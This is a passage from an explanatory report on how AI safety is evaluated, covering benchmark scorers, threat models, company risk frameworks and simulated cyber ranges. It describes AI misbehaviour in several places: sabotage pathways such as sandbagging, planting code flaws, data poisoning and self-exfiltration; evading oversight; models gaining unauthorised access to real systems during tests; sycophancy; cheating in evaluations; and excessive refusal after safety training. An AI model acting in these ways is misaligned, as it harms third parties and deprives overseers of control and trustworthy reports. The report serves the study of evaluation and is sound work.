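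Mixing the items also distorts comparisons between developers. If HarmBench measured refusal alone, an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model with the same estimated ability should be equally likely to pass any item. Stewart and colleagues found 13 items on which they were not. After they matched models separately on each kind of request, only one such item remained. They are cautious about the cause because the closer matching could also have removed real differences between the developers, and because the comparison covers 21 OpenAI models and 11 from Anthropic. The results apply only to HELM's version of HarmBench.

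### The scorer and the missing risks

A safety score can depend more on the scorer, the program that judges the answers, than on the questions. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) compares five benchmarks that all draw their categories of harm from the usage policies of large AI companies. Thirteen open models answered each benchmark's prompts, and all five scorers rated the answers. On the ForbiddenQuestions prompts, that benchmark's own scorer rated 97% of answers unsafe, while JailbreakBench's scorer, which looks for specific harmful details, rated 12% of the same answers unsafe.

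Changing the scorer typically moved a model's unsafe rate by about 16 percentage points, compared with 10 for changing the prompts. The scorer had the larger effect for only 8 of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive. Rankings changed most in the middle. Gemma-2 stayed among the three safest models and two models whose refusals had been removed stayed among the four least safe, while a model tuned for finance moved across nine places. A buyer can therefore rely on a leaderboard to rule out the worst candidates, but the difference between fifth and eighth place is weak evidence that one model is safer than another.

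Agreement also depended on the type of harm. Benchmarks ranked models similarly on concrete harms such as fraud and adult content, but not on privacy, political campaigning or hate, where much depends on context.

Many risks are missing from safety benchmarks altogether. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and classified them by hand, so the shares it reports are approximate.

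| Feature | Share of the 210 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Use fixed, predefined data | 89% |
| Test only known risks with predetermined triggers | 81% |
| Rely mainly or only on pass/fail rates | 79% |
| Rely on isolated single-turn exchanges | 68% |
| State which risks they leave out | 34% |

A pass/fail rate counts an insult and a recipe for nerve gas as one failure each. Only 36 of the benchmarks distinguish degrees of severity, and just 14 of those give a principled reason for the degrees they use. A single-turn test sends one message and judges one reply, so it misses cases where a user splits a forbidden request into ten innocent ones.

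Some of the most serious risks get the least benchmark coverage. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions that found none on the abilities central to a loss of control over AI, such as evading human oversight. Some newer benchmarks, including ForesightSafety Bench, do cover AI systems that copy themselves.

Yu and colleagues describe safety benchmarks as proxies of proxies. A benchmark's makers first turn an abstract harm into a set of prompts, then reduce the model's answers to a number. Either step can lose information, so halving a toxicity score need not halve the harm that users suffer. Yu and colleagues propose ways to estimate risk from failure rates, but these require information about how a model is used, which no benchmark contains.

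### When a score becomes the target

The studies discussed so far use scores to measure finished models. Developers also use scores during development, to judge a training method or choose a checkpoint. Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target, and this can happen to safety scores without anyone cheating.

Training tends to raise a score in whatever way is easiest, and for a refusal benchmark that may be refusing everything. *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026) compares two methods of training a model to resist harmful requests. The methods had similar results on HarmBench, but differed on 1,000 harmless requests that look harmful. The original model refused 53% of these requests, compared with 66% after training with one method and 99% with the other. A developer who looked only at HarmBench would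 have had no reason to prefer the method with fewer mistaken refusals.

A model can sometimes score well without distinguishing safe from unsafe at all. In R-Judge, models label records of agents' actions as safe or unsafe, and the main score, F1, does not directly count safe records labelled correctly. Wang and colleagues calculated that a program that always answers "unsafe" would score 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models they tested. Training those five models for a higher F1 could raise their scores by pushing them towards labelling everything unsafe. The program's balanced accuracy, which averages its success rates on safe and unsafe records, would be 0.5, no better than guessing.

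Choosing the checkpoint with the best safety score tends to inflate the reported score. Suppose a developer has 20 checkpoints that would each refuse 90% of harmful requests in the long run, and tests each on 100 requests. By luck, some will score above 90% and some below, and the best will typically score about 95%. If the developer releases that checkpoint and reports its score, the report overstates its safety by about five points. The same checkpoint would score about 90% on a fresh set of requests.

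Test results are even less informative if the developer retrains the model after every failure and stops when it passes. Every model released this way passes the test, whether or not it is safe, so a pass is little evidence of how the model handles anything beyond the cases tested. It may have learned to handle those cases while still failing on similar ones. Ignoring the results would be no better, since the point of testing is to find and fix problems. A developer can keep some tests informative by using them rarely, ideally once, when the work is finished, and using other tests throughout training.

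### What better scores can and cannot fix

Reporting sub-scores is the simplest improvement. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recommend separate scores for traits that turn out to be distinct, and a justification for the weights in any combined score. With sub-scores, a reader could see that one of the imaginary models above quotes song lyrics and the other helps with chemical weapons. Sub-scores are less precise than the overall score, however, because each is based on fewer items. For a model that passes 90% of the time, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points on all 398 HarmBench items but over 6 points on the 22 items in its smallest category. Evaluators who want useful sub-scores need more items in the categories that matter most.

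Refreshing the items deals with saturation and with models that have seen the test in training, but it makes this year's scores hard to compare with last year's. Item response theory can partly solve this by placing models that answered different items on a common scale, provided the old and new sets share enough items. Keeping items private makes them harder to train on but also harder for outsiders to criticise, and the work on HarmBench would have been impossible without item-level results. Secrecy also does not help against a developer who can run the private test on every checkpoint.

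Ren and colleagues ask the makers of new safety benchmarks to publish how strongly their scores correlate with capabilities. Desai and colleagues have made this easier by releasing their results for all 53 models, so benchmark makers can test some of the same models and compare. They should also report how many models the correlation is based on, because the trade-off that Wang and colleagues first saw quickly disappeared.

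These measures work best against the faults of averaging, such as counting one trait several times or letting a strength in one area cancel a weakness in another. An evaluator who never combines results avoids these faults. But saturation, unreliable scoring, omitted risks and training to the test can affect any proxy, including one built from a detailed scenario.

GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run, so the network can no longer be used to measure how much better a stronger model would be. If a developer trained models on this network until they stopped attacking it, the result would be no more trustworthy than a score on a benchmark the models had been trained on.

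Scenario tests are also harder to check by the methods described here. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues could find three factors because they had thousands of items and well over a hundred models, and Stewart and colleagues needed 81 models to analyze a single benchmark. The institute ran three models on one network, which is too few models for a useful correlation. Whether such a test measures the right thing therefore has to be judged by how closely the simulated network, and the attack on it, resemble real ones.

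## Writing a threat model and deriving what to test

To judge how closely a simulated attack resembles a real one, evaluators need a description of the real one. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) gives a procedure for writing this description and turning it into a test. The evaluator names the decision the test will inform, writes threat models, narrows them to risk scenarios, identifies the critical capabilities, and sets a threshold for each. Gekker and colleagues, practitioners at the company Pattern Labs, draw mainly on cybersecurity and leave experimental validation to future work.

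### From a decision to a threshold

In their example, a decision maker, much like a regulator, must choose whether to allow the deployment of an AI system. The concern is that software developers with no security training could use it to attack critical infrastructure. Before designing the test, the evaluator asks who will use the result and how. If an automatic rule will use it, the test must produce a clear verdict, whereas experts can also use partial results. Here, experts will read the results, and the decision covers one country for one year. This narrow scope saves some work, since the evaluator can skip nuclear plant scenarios if the country has no nuclear plants.

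The threat model is still broad. The attacker could be a stranger on another continent or one of the operator's own employees. Gekker and colleagues choose an employee, who could work at any kind of critical infrastructure operator. An evaluator can then fill in the rest of a risk scenario. For example, a programmer at a regional water company might use a commercial model to disrupt the company's systems within the next year.

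Such an attack takes several abilities, and testing all of them would waste effort on those the programmer already has. Gekker and colleagues advise evaluators to look for bottlenecks that hold attackers back, for the hardest parts of the job, and for abilities that would let an attacker operate on a much larger scale. The programmer can write code, knows the workplace, and doesn't need to study the target from outside, so a model's help with these adds little. The programmer lacks skill at attacking, especially at lateral movement, which means getting from one computer to more important ones on the same network while still being able to run malicious code. For a stranger, the bottleneck might be getting into the network at all, which would require a different test.

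A critical capability has to be one that the attacker needs. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) points out that a model's failure on a test is reassuring only if success is necessary for the dangerous task. If the programmer's ordinary login already opens the system that runs the pumps, the attacker doesn't need lateral movement, and a model that is very bad at it could still help with the attack. An evaluator can check for this by trying to complete the scenario on paper without the critical capability. If the attack can succeed by another route, the test has to cover that route as well.

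The last step is to set the threshold. An evaluator can derive it from a level of risk that somebody has judged unacceptable, or from what attackers can already do without the model. Gekker and colleagues ask for a threshold that is reasonably convenient to measure, corresponds closely to the threat, and lets experts agree on whether a model has crossed it. They want any argument about the threshold to happen before testing, because afterwards everyone knows which answer would let the release go ahead.

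In the example, malicious code that basic security software would catch poses little danger to a monitored network. The threshold is therefore the ability to produce code that moves through the network and causes damage in 10% of attempts. Evaluators can test this against the security products that the country requires its infrastructure operators to run, including those due in the next year.

Gekker and colleagues do not derive the 10% threshold, and whether it is sensible depends on the scenario. If failed attempts go unnoticed, the programmer can keep trying, and seven independent attempts at 10% each give a 52% chance of at least one success. If the first failure alerts the security team, the chance stays close to 10%. The threshold also determines how much testing is enough. A model that succeeds exactly 10% of the time still has about a 5% chance of failing 29 runs in a row, so five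 or six failed runs are very weak evidence that a model is below the threshold.

Gekker and colleagues also recommend testing somewhat below the threshold, to detect when a model is approaching it. This gives a useful warning only if the gap between the weaker ability and the dangerous one is large enough. Barnett and Thiergart argue that nobody can currently predict the size of that gap, or be sure that it exists. A developer that tests rarely, or whose models improve in large jumps, needs a wider margin.

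### Absolute, marginal and residual risk

Before designing tests, the evaluator also has to decide what kind of risk to measure. Gekker and colleagues distinguish three kinds, each of which requires a different test.

| Kind of risk | Question in the insider example | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute | How likely is a damaging attack by someone using the model? | The model without safeguards, on the whole task |
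| Marginal | How much likelier is it than with the other tools available? | The same task with the model and without it |
| Residual | How much does the model add if its safeguards hold? | The finished product with its safeguards on |

Suppose programmers in a trial succeed in 12% of attempts with the unprotected model, 9% with a search engine and older models, and 9.5% with the protected product. The absolute figure, 12%, is over the threshold. The marginal figure is 3 percentage points, and the residual figure is 0.5 points. A decision maker could reasonably block the release based on the absolute figure or approve it based on the residual figure.

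An estimate of residual risk depends on the assumption that the safeguards are running. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reports that Anthropic discovered an eleven-month gap in its biological safeguards and downgraded its February verdict as a result. Nobody had to defeat the filters because they were off, and a test of the filters themselves would not have revealed this. An evaluation of residual risk therefore needs evidence about where the safeguards operate as well as how well they work.

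Measuring marginal risk against the best model already on sale can hide a gradual rise in total risk. If each new model adds 3 points to the success rate, four releases add 12 points, even though no single release looks like a large step. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) finds that several companies measure risk relative to competitors, and warns that this could let the whole industry's standards slip. A fixed baseline avoids this problem. For one of its biological weapons thresholds, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) suggests comparing with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023.

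These terms also change meaning between documents. Gekker and colleagues measure marginal risk against the other technology and information people can get. Anthropic uses "marginal" for the risk its systems add to the risk from other developers' systems, and in its risk reports "absolute" can mean the risk if every developer had similar models and practices. Its policy also describes absolute risk as what is left after mitigations, which is closer to what others call residual risk. Anyone comparing two companies' statements about marginal risk should first check which baseline each uses. Anthropic requires more scrutiny of arguments from marginal risk. If such an argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, its board and the trust that oversees the company must approve the risk report, in addition to its chief executive and the official in charge of the policy.

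### What companies and the EU ask for

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from February assesses four threat models. The table pairs each with the threshold in the company's July 2026 policy.

| Threat model | Source of the harm | Threshold | Assessment in February |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known types of chemical or biological weapon | People with basic technical training | The model significantly helps them make or obtain a weapon and use it | Very low but not negligible |
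| Novel chemical or biological weapons | A well-resourced team | The model can stand in for scarce, world-leading specialists | Low, with substantial uncertainty |
| Sabotage | The model itself | The model has enough access, autonomy and guile to make sabotage plausible | Very low but not negligible |
| Automated research | People or models using very rapid progress | The model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation | Very low |

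The threshold for novel weapons is a good example of Gekker and colleagues' third step because Anthropic names a specific bottleneck, expertise that perhaps a few hundred people in the world have. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts this as a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that route, since a team might get around the shortage of experts in another way, such as by running many more experiments.

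Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) follows the February one and renames sabotage "misalignment in high-stakes settings". According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company raised its estimate of that risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Neither risk report has a separate threat model for people who use the company's models to hack.

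OpenAI chooses its threat models using criteria published in its Preparedness Framework. Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI tracks an area of risk if five conditions are met. There must be a plausible route from the model's abilities to the harm, and OpenAI must be able to measure those abilities. The harm must be severe, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must be "net new", meaning that people could not cause it as easily with the tools of 2021. It must also be either immediate or impossible to remedy. Using these criteria, OpenAI chose to track biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

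Stelling and colleagues credit OpenAI for stating its criteria but criticise it for not explaining why the risks it leaves out fail them. The most awkward of the five criteria is that a risk must be measurable. This keeps the company from making promises it cannot check, but a serious danger can be left out because nobody has worked out how to test for it.

The European Union asks for something close to Gekker and colleagues' second step in its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, finished in July 2025. The Code is voluntary, but a company that signs can use it to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Signatories with the most capable models must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other large-scale risks that their model could pose. For each risk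 they identify, they develop scenarios and use them to model how the harm could happen. The number of scenarios and their level of detail need only be "appropriate", so companies have much discretion over both.

Harmful manipulation is on the EU's list but is not one of Anthropic's four threat models or OpenAI's three tracked areas. Anthropic notes that its policy does not cover every legal duty and that it deals with the rest in separate documents. A company can therefore have one list of threats that it chose and another that a regulator chose, and readers may mistake either for the complete list.

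### Harm from the model's own behaviour

In the insider example, gaps in the human attacker's skill determine what to test, but there is no such attacker when the model itself might do the harm. Anthropic (2025) examined this case in a pilot report on whether its model Claude Opus 4 might commit sabotage, and judged the risk to be very low but not completely negligible. Anthropic was moderately confident that the model had no consistent dangerous goals and could not reliably carry out complex sabotage unnoticed. It found these general points reassuring but insufficient on their own.

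The February 2026 report therefore assesses eight separate pathways to disaster:

- The model holds back effort across safety research in general, or sabotages a particular piece of it.
- It leaves hidden weaknesses in code for a later misaligned model to use, or poisons that later model's training data.
- It copies itself out of the company and operates on its own, or keeps an unauthorised copy running inside.
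- It undermines research at another AI developer, or decisions in a major government.

Gekker and colleagues' steps work on these pathways with some changes. For hidden weaknesses in code, the decision might be whether to let a model change the company's training software with little human review. In the scenario, over six months, the model inserts a flaw into the part of that software that controls access to training data. A model that writes good code can easily write flawed code, so the hard part is getting the flaw past reviewers without revealing the plan in its reasoning. An evaluator could instruct the model to insert flaws, measure the share that get through, and set a threshold for that share. A separate test would have to show whether the model ever inserts flaws without being instructed to.

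Anthropic defines the threshold for sabotage partly by how much people rely on the system and how much access they give it. In its February report, Anthropic considers sabotage very unlikely if humans review everything a rather unreliable model does, and highly plausible if models routinely do important technical work with very little oversight. A company could therefore cross the threshold by giving an unchanged model new permissions, so changes in access should trigger a new assessment, just as new models do.

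Comparing the model with other tools is also less helpful here. An evaluator needs only a fair comparison to show that a model adds little to what a criminal could already do. But Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluators have to find something close to the true limit of a model's abilities to show that it could not carry out sabotage, and a model might deliberately underperform.

Much of the case in Anthropic's August report depends on whether the models have one ability that several pathways require. The report's first claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to evade the oversight that would reveal misbehaviour. Testing for a shared requirement like this is efficient because one finding bears on many scenarios. Relying on it also makes the argument fragile, since, as thezvi notes, Anthropic concedes that many of its other claims would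 fail if this one were wrong.

### Scenarios that nobody wrote down

Every argument of this kind assumes that the list of threats is complete enough. Barnett and Thiergart think an evaluator might be able to justify this assumption for misuse, if the people writing the list can find every route that a malicious person could. That would be hard if the attacker is a state. They think it is harder still for autonomous AI systems, which may notice routes that no human has thought of, and not feasible at all for future systems of that kind. They propose that developers publish such assumptions and justify them to outside experts, and that regulators halt development if the justification is inadequate.

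Anthropic's August report partly does this by listing "Threat modeling is sufficient" as a separate claim. thezvi disagrees with the claim because the eight pathways are the ones Anthropic has thought about and defended against, so its success on them is little evidence about the ones it missed.

Testing for one ability can partly address harms that the threat model doesn't list. Many unlisted forms of sabotage would also require a model to act secretly for a long time, so good evidence that it cannot do so is evidence against them too. But this only works for harms that require that ability, and some harms need no secrecy.

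Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), for example, describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. Their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. None of the eight pathways describes a model attacking a stranger's computers after a tester has told it that the exercise is a simulation. The incidents were far less serious than the catastrophes in the pathways, but this kind of evidence led Anthropic to raise its estimate in August. A first search of about 141,000 transcripts missed one of the four incidents, and a later search of about 481 million found no others as serious.

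On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version turned out to be markedly sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

According to OpenAI's account, published in early May, the new version did well on standard evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. The company had also run safety evaluations, which concentrated on direct harms from a malicious user. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to launch because of the positive results. It thought the likely cause of the sycophancy was a combination of changes to training, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which tend to favour answers that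 agree with the user.

Sycophancy was a known risk. Researchers had been measuring it for years, and OpenAI's own guidelines for model behaviour already warned against it. The failure was that no scenario connected this tendency to a test that could stop a release. A threat model could have done so, for example by describing a person in a mental health crisis who asks ChatGPT whether to stop taking medication. A standard sycophancy benchmark might have done so too, but many of those check whether a model repeats a user's wrong answer to a factual question, and a model could pass while still encouraging a user to make a harmful decision.

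The case is evidence against relying on a short list of catastrophic scenarios, but it does little to support starting from benchmarks instead, because most safety benchmarks also test only known risks. It might have helped to take the testers' unease seriously and run an open-ended search for behaviour that nobody had listed.

### Who writes the list, and what it leaves out

A developer that writes its own threat models can, even in good faith, favour threats it already knows how to handle. Under Anthropic's policy, the company's own experts draft the risk report, and the chief executive and the official in charge of the policy normally approve it. Stelling and colleagues, most of them from the non-profit SaferAI, assessed the published safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria. The frameworks scored from 7% to 32% on identifying risks, with a median of 16%.

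No company scored above 10% for having a process to find kinds of risk it had not already listed, or for using red-teaming results to revise its account of the risks. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 scored above 10% for explaining why they had left risks out. Meta scored highest on risk modelling, at 41%, because it publishes concrete scenarios, such as the fully automated compromise of a well-protected corporate network, and the abilities that each would require.

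The criteria behind these percentages come from an ideal that one of the assessors had helped propose, based on industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and a low score may partly reflect how young AI risk management is. SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework. The assessment covers what companies have promised in writing, and a company could do more or less than its framework requires. It also covers a version of Anthropic's policy that the company has since replaced. The current version requires each risk report to state the criteria for choosing threat models.

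Outside review can catch omissions. METR, an independent evaluator, found in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that the argument in Anthropic's February report omitted the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. But reviewers' independence has limits. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions.

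Scenario-based results are also hard to compare. If one company tests insiders at water companies and another tests ransomware gangs, nobody can tell from the results which model is more dangerous. Verbal ratings do not help much, because "low" has no agreed meaning, and all twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. Sharing a scenario would solve part of this problem, because a regulator could compare outcomes if several developers ran the same insider test against the same security products, with the same effort to draw out each model's abilities. However, developers could then train for that test, as they can for a benchmark.

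Comparison matters less for a release decision, because the developer mainly needs to know whether its own model crosses the threshold. A regulator deciding which companies to inspect first has more reason to want a common scale.

The strongest objection is that dramatic scenarios take attention away from common harms. Anyone who imagines a big enough disaster can make a case for testing it, however unlikely it is. A team that spends its year on engineered pandemics may have no time for bad medical advice or fraud, which are certain to affect some users. The company Cohere left autonomous AI and nuclear risks out of its framework partly because it considered the research on them immature and lacking clear threat models.

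Developers reply that some harms, such as the release of a pathogen, cannot be undone, whereas OpenAI could withdraw its sycophantic update within days. This is why OpenAI requires a tracked harm to be immediate or impossible to remedy. It is a good reason to test for such harms before release, even when they are unlikely, but a weak reason to neglect other harms. Sycophancy would have failed OpenAI's criteria for a tracked risk because it is neither new nor likely to kill thousands of people at once, yet it could do real damage to a vulnerable person in the three days before anyone acted. Developers can fix common harms after release only if they look for them and act on what they find. Inexpensive standard tests are well suited to finding these harms, and they leave experts more time for the scenarios that need it.

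### Making the list less dependent on imagination

Engineers in other fields use systematic methods to find hazards, so they don't rely only on someone thinking of them. One is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT. Analysts first state the losses they want to prevent. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback the controllers receive. For every control action, they ask whether it could cause harm if it happened, failed to happen, came at the wrong time or in the wrong order, went on too long, or stopped too soon. Finally, they work out what could lead to each harmful case.

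A diagram of the GPT-4o update would include users' ratings, which now influenced training, and testers' comments, which went to the people approving the release. An analyst would have had to ask when rewarding the model for a thumbs-up could cause harm, and sycophancy is a fairly obvious answer. The analyst would also have had to ask what happens if a tester has doubts and nobody delays the launch. The right answers are easy to find in hindsight, but the method helps beforehand because it makes people ask about parts of the system that nobody suspects.

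Some early evidence suggests that this works for AI. In 2025 Simon Mylius applied STPA to a published safety argument about an AI agent working inside a company, and found causes of failure that a less structured analysis might miss. The method still depends on an accurate diagram. If the analysts wrongly believe a test environment has no internet connection, they will leave the connection out of the diagram. A highly capable model might also act through a channel that is not in the diagram.

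Regularly revising a threat model catches some of the threats that the first version misses. Gekker and colleagues expect evaluators to refine their threat models while they build the tests, because they think defining every threat in advance is often unfeasible. Anthropic plans a risk report every three to six months, with extra analyses for significantly more capable models. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) covered the risks from Claude Mythos Preview in April, between the two main reports. Incidents, newly granted access, and many people using the model in an unexpected way are also good reasons to revise a threat model. OpenAI said one lesson of the GPT-4o episode was how many people had begun to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

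Frequent revision makes it easier to move a threshold just before a model reaches it. Anthropic released five versions of its policy between February and July 2026 and publishes marked-up comparisons (Anthropic, 2026), so outsiders can at least see what has changed. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies' commitments had weakened without clear justification, and thezvi expects developers to adjust a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. Some adjustments will be improvements, since a threshold written two years ago may describe an attack that no longer makes sense. A developer can show whether a revision changed the outcome by fixing the new threshold before it tests the next model, then reporting the result against both the old and new thresholds. If the model crosses only the old one, readers can ask for the reasons behind the revision.

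## Choosing a test for each scenario

Once evaluators have chosen a critical capability and a threshold, they need a test. Tests range from a quiz that a model can finish in minutes to a trial that keeps volunteers in a laboratory for weeks. Those that more closely resemble the real harm usually cost more, so it makes sense to start with a cheap test and run a more realistic one only if the first doesn't settle the decision.

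| Type of test | What a failure can help rule out | What a success leaves open | Cost | How fast it goes out of date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | Help that depends on the model knowing the subject | Whether anyone can act on the knowledge | Very low | Often within a year |
| Short tasks | Help with one particular skill | Whether the model can link many steps | Low | Within a year or so at recent rates |
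| Long agent tasks | Unaided work of the same kind | Whether it works against a defended target or at a laboratory bench | Moderate | Within a few model releases |
| Simulated environments | Unaided attacks on similar or harder targets | Whether real defenders would stop the attack | Months to build, then sometimes hundreds of dollars a run | Possibly at first use |
| Trials with people | Large uplift for people like the volunteers | Whether they could manage the steps left out of the trial | Months of work by many people | The result ages with every new model |

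### Questions and short tasks

Knowledge questions are easy to run because software can put hundreds of them to a model and mark the answers. For a while they were also enough, because a model that did badly on a biology quiz was unlikely to be much help to someone making a weapon. *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, an early 2025 article in Transformer, reports the view of Lawrence Chan of METR that developers implicitly relied on low benchmark scores to justify their releases.

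This argument stopped holding as scores rose. Models reached human level on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that are hard to answer by searching the web, within a year of its release in 2023. LAB-Bench, a set of practical biology questions, came out in July 2024. By September, an OpenAI model scored 75% on its questions about correcting errors in laboratory instructions, close to the roughly 79% scored by experts with internet access.

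Benchmark makers can respond with harder questions. *LABBench2* (2026) has models write their own answers, and some of its questions require them to find documents or work with files. Accuracy was between 26% and 46% lower than on the original benchmark, depending on the model. The lower scores let evaluators measure progress again, but a low score on a hard test is weaker evidence that a model lacks dangerous knowledge than a low score on an easy one, because a model that fails hard questions may still know enough to be dangerous.

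Multiple choice lets a model recognise an answer it could not have produced on its own, so a low score on a multiple-choice test is more reassuring than a low score on a test with written answers. A model that fails when answering from memory might succeed with a web search, so evaluators should give it the tools the attacker in the scenario would have.

A high knowledge score is harder to interpret. *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separately measured how much 12 commercial models knew about dangerous chemistry and biology, how well they resisted persistent attempts to extract it, and how usable their dangerous answers were when they gave any. Models with similar knowledge differed markedly in resistance, and the three measures correlated only weakly to moderately (0.33 to 0.56). A knowledge score therefore overstates the risk from a product that keeps refusing under such attempts.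 It is a better guide to risk when the scenario's attacker has a model that doesn't refuse.

Short tasks require a model to do something, such as find the flaw in a single program. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports that the model solved 20 of 22 such tasks at least once. Counting a task as solved after one success makes sense when the aim is to rule out an ability, because one success shows that the model can do the task. The count is less useful for estimating how often an attack would work.

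Short hacking challenges also leave out much of what makes a real attack difficult. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, explains that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) moved from adapting public challenges to building its own networks because the challenges were too simple and unrealistic and represented defensive monitoring poorly. Risk modelling also led the institute to want tests closer to a whole attack.

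These challenges go out of date quickly too. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that the model had a perfect score on the public benchmark ExploitBench when it came out. AISI measures tasks by how long they take human experts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber task leading models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that pace, a set whose longest task was eight times as long as current models could complete would be out of date in about 14 months. AISI has since found that newer models exceeded its earlier trends, so the set may go out of date even sooner.

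### Long tasks

A long agent task tests whether a model can plan, use tools and recover from its own mistakes. *ABC-Bench* (2026) does this for biology, with tasks that combine biological and programming skills. Leading models match or exceed human experts on it. To check one result physically, *ABC-Bench* had a model write and run a protocol on a laboratory robot, which assembled pieces of DNA. This is useful evidence that the scores reflect what models can do in a physical lab, although it covers only one model and one procedure.

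Irregular's longer cyber tests separated GPT-6 Astra from GPT-5.6 Sol more clearly than a saturated quiz could. On a suite that requires a full attack from start to finish, the average success rate rose from 27% for Sol to 59% for Astra. On FrontierCyber, which uses real software and hardware, Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium and 39% of the hard, and neither model solved any in the top "elite" category. An evaluator can conclude that Astra did not reach the elite level under Irregular's conditions, but would be wrong to conclude that it cannot find serious flaws in real products.

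### AISI's hardest simulated network

A simulated environment combines many tasks in a setting that resembles the target. AISI's earlier simulated networks contained a chain of weaknesses for models to find. Its hardest network, Zero Energy, has no planted route. It represents the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research sections. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. The network ran automated protection on its computers, and the models started with no login details. Their only instruction was to gain administrative control of the research section.

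| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The five-hour figure in many headlines is the length of GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which cost about $50. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to check them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier networks.

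Thesis9 reports that AISI considers these successes sufficient to meet one of the two alternative conditions for OpenAI's Critical rating, the one about new attacks on well-defended targets. Zero Energy does not test the other condition, which concerns previously unknown flaws in many real systems. A test on real software, such as FrontierCyber, comes closer to testing it.

Whether the attack would work on a real company is less certain. Nobody monitored the network, and no automated system responded to the intrusion as a security team would, so the models could act conspicuously without consequences. AISI had also switched off one built-in Windows protection because it did not work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users. This could make an attack harder, because there are fewer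 ways in, or easier, because there is less to search.

A misconfigured router also let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into first, so in effect they began with a foothold inside the company. How much this matters depends on the scenario. The disgruntled programmer at the water company is already inside, so the error does little to weaken the result for that threat. For a gang attacking a hospital from another country, getting in may be the hardest part, and the test provides little evidence about it. AISI plans to test inside and outside starting points separately in the next version.

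Even for the programmer, Zero Energy is only a partial match. Its runs ended once a model had administrative control, while Gekker and colleagues' threshold requires code that then causes damage, tested against the security products that the country's operators use. AISI also had the models work alone and did not measure how much they would help a human attacker. It regards the results as a minimum because a larger budget or a person steering the model could improve them.

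More realism would answer some of these questions, but it carries its own risks. Zero Energy had no internet connection. In an earlier cyber evaluation, AISI gave agents internet access because real attackers have it. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how some of those agents acted against real people. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests, tightened its controls on internet access and added live monitoring before it resumed most of them around the start of October.

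A simulation can also contain shortcuts that a real target would not. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Evaluators therefore have to read the record of a successful run before they count it, which adds to the work.

The Zero Energy test took five months to design, build and secure. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026) reports that AISI had expected it to hold "for a lot longer". Evaluators can still use the test to check whether a weaker model has caught up, and they can add defenders to make it harder.

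### Two trials with people

When the scenario is a novice using a model to do dangerous biology, the closest safe test is to give novices a harmless version of the work and see whether models help them. Two such trials came out in February 2026, and their results seem to contradict each other.

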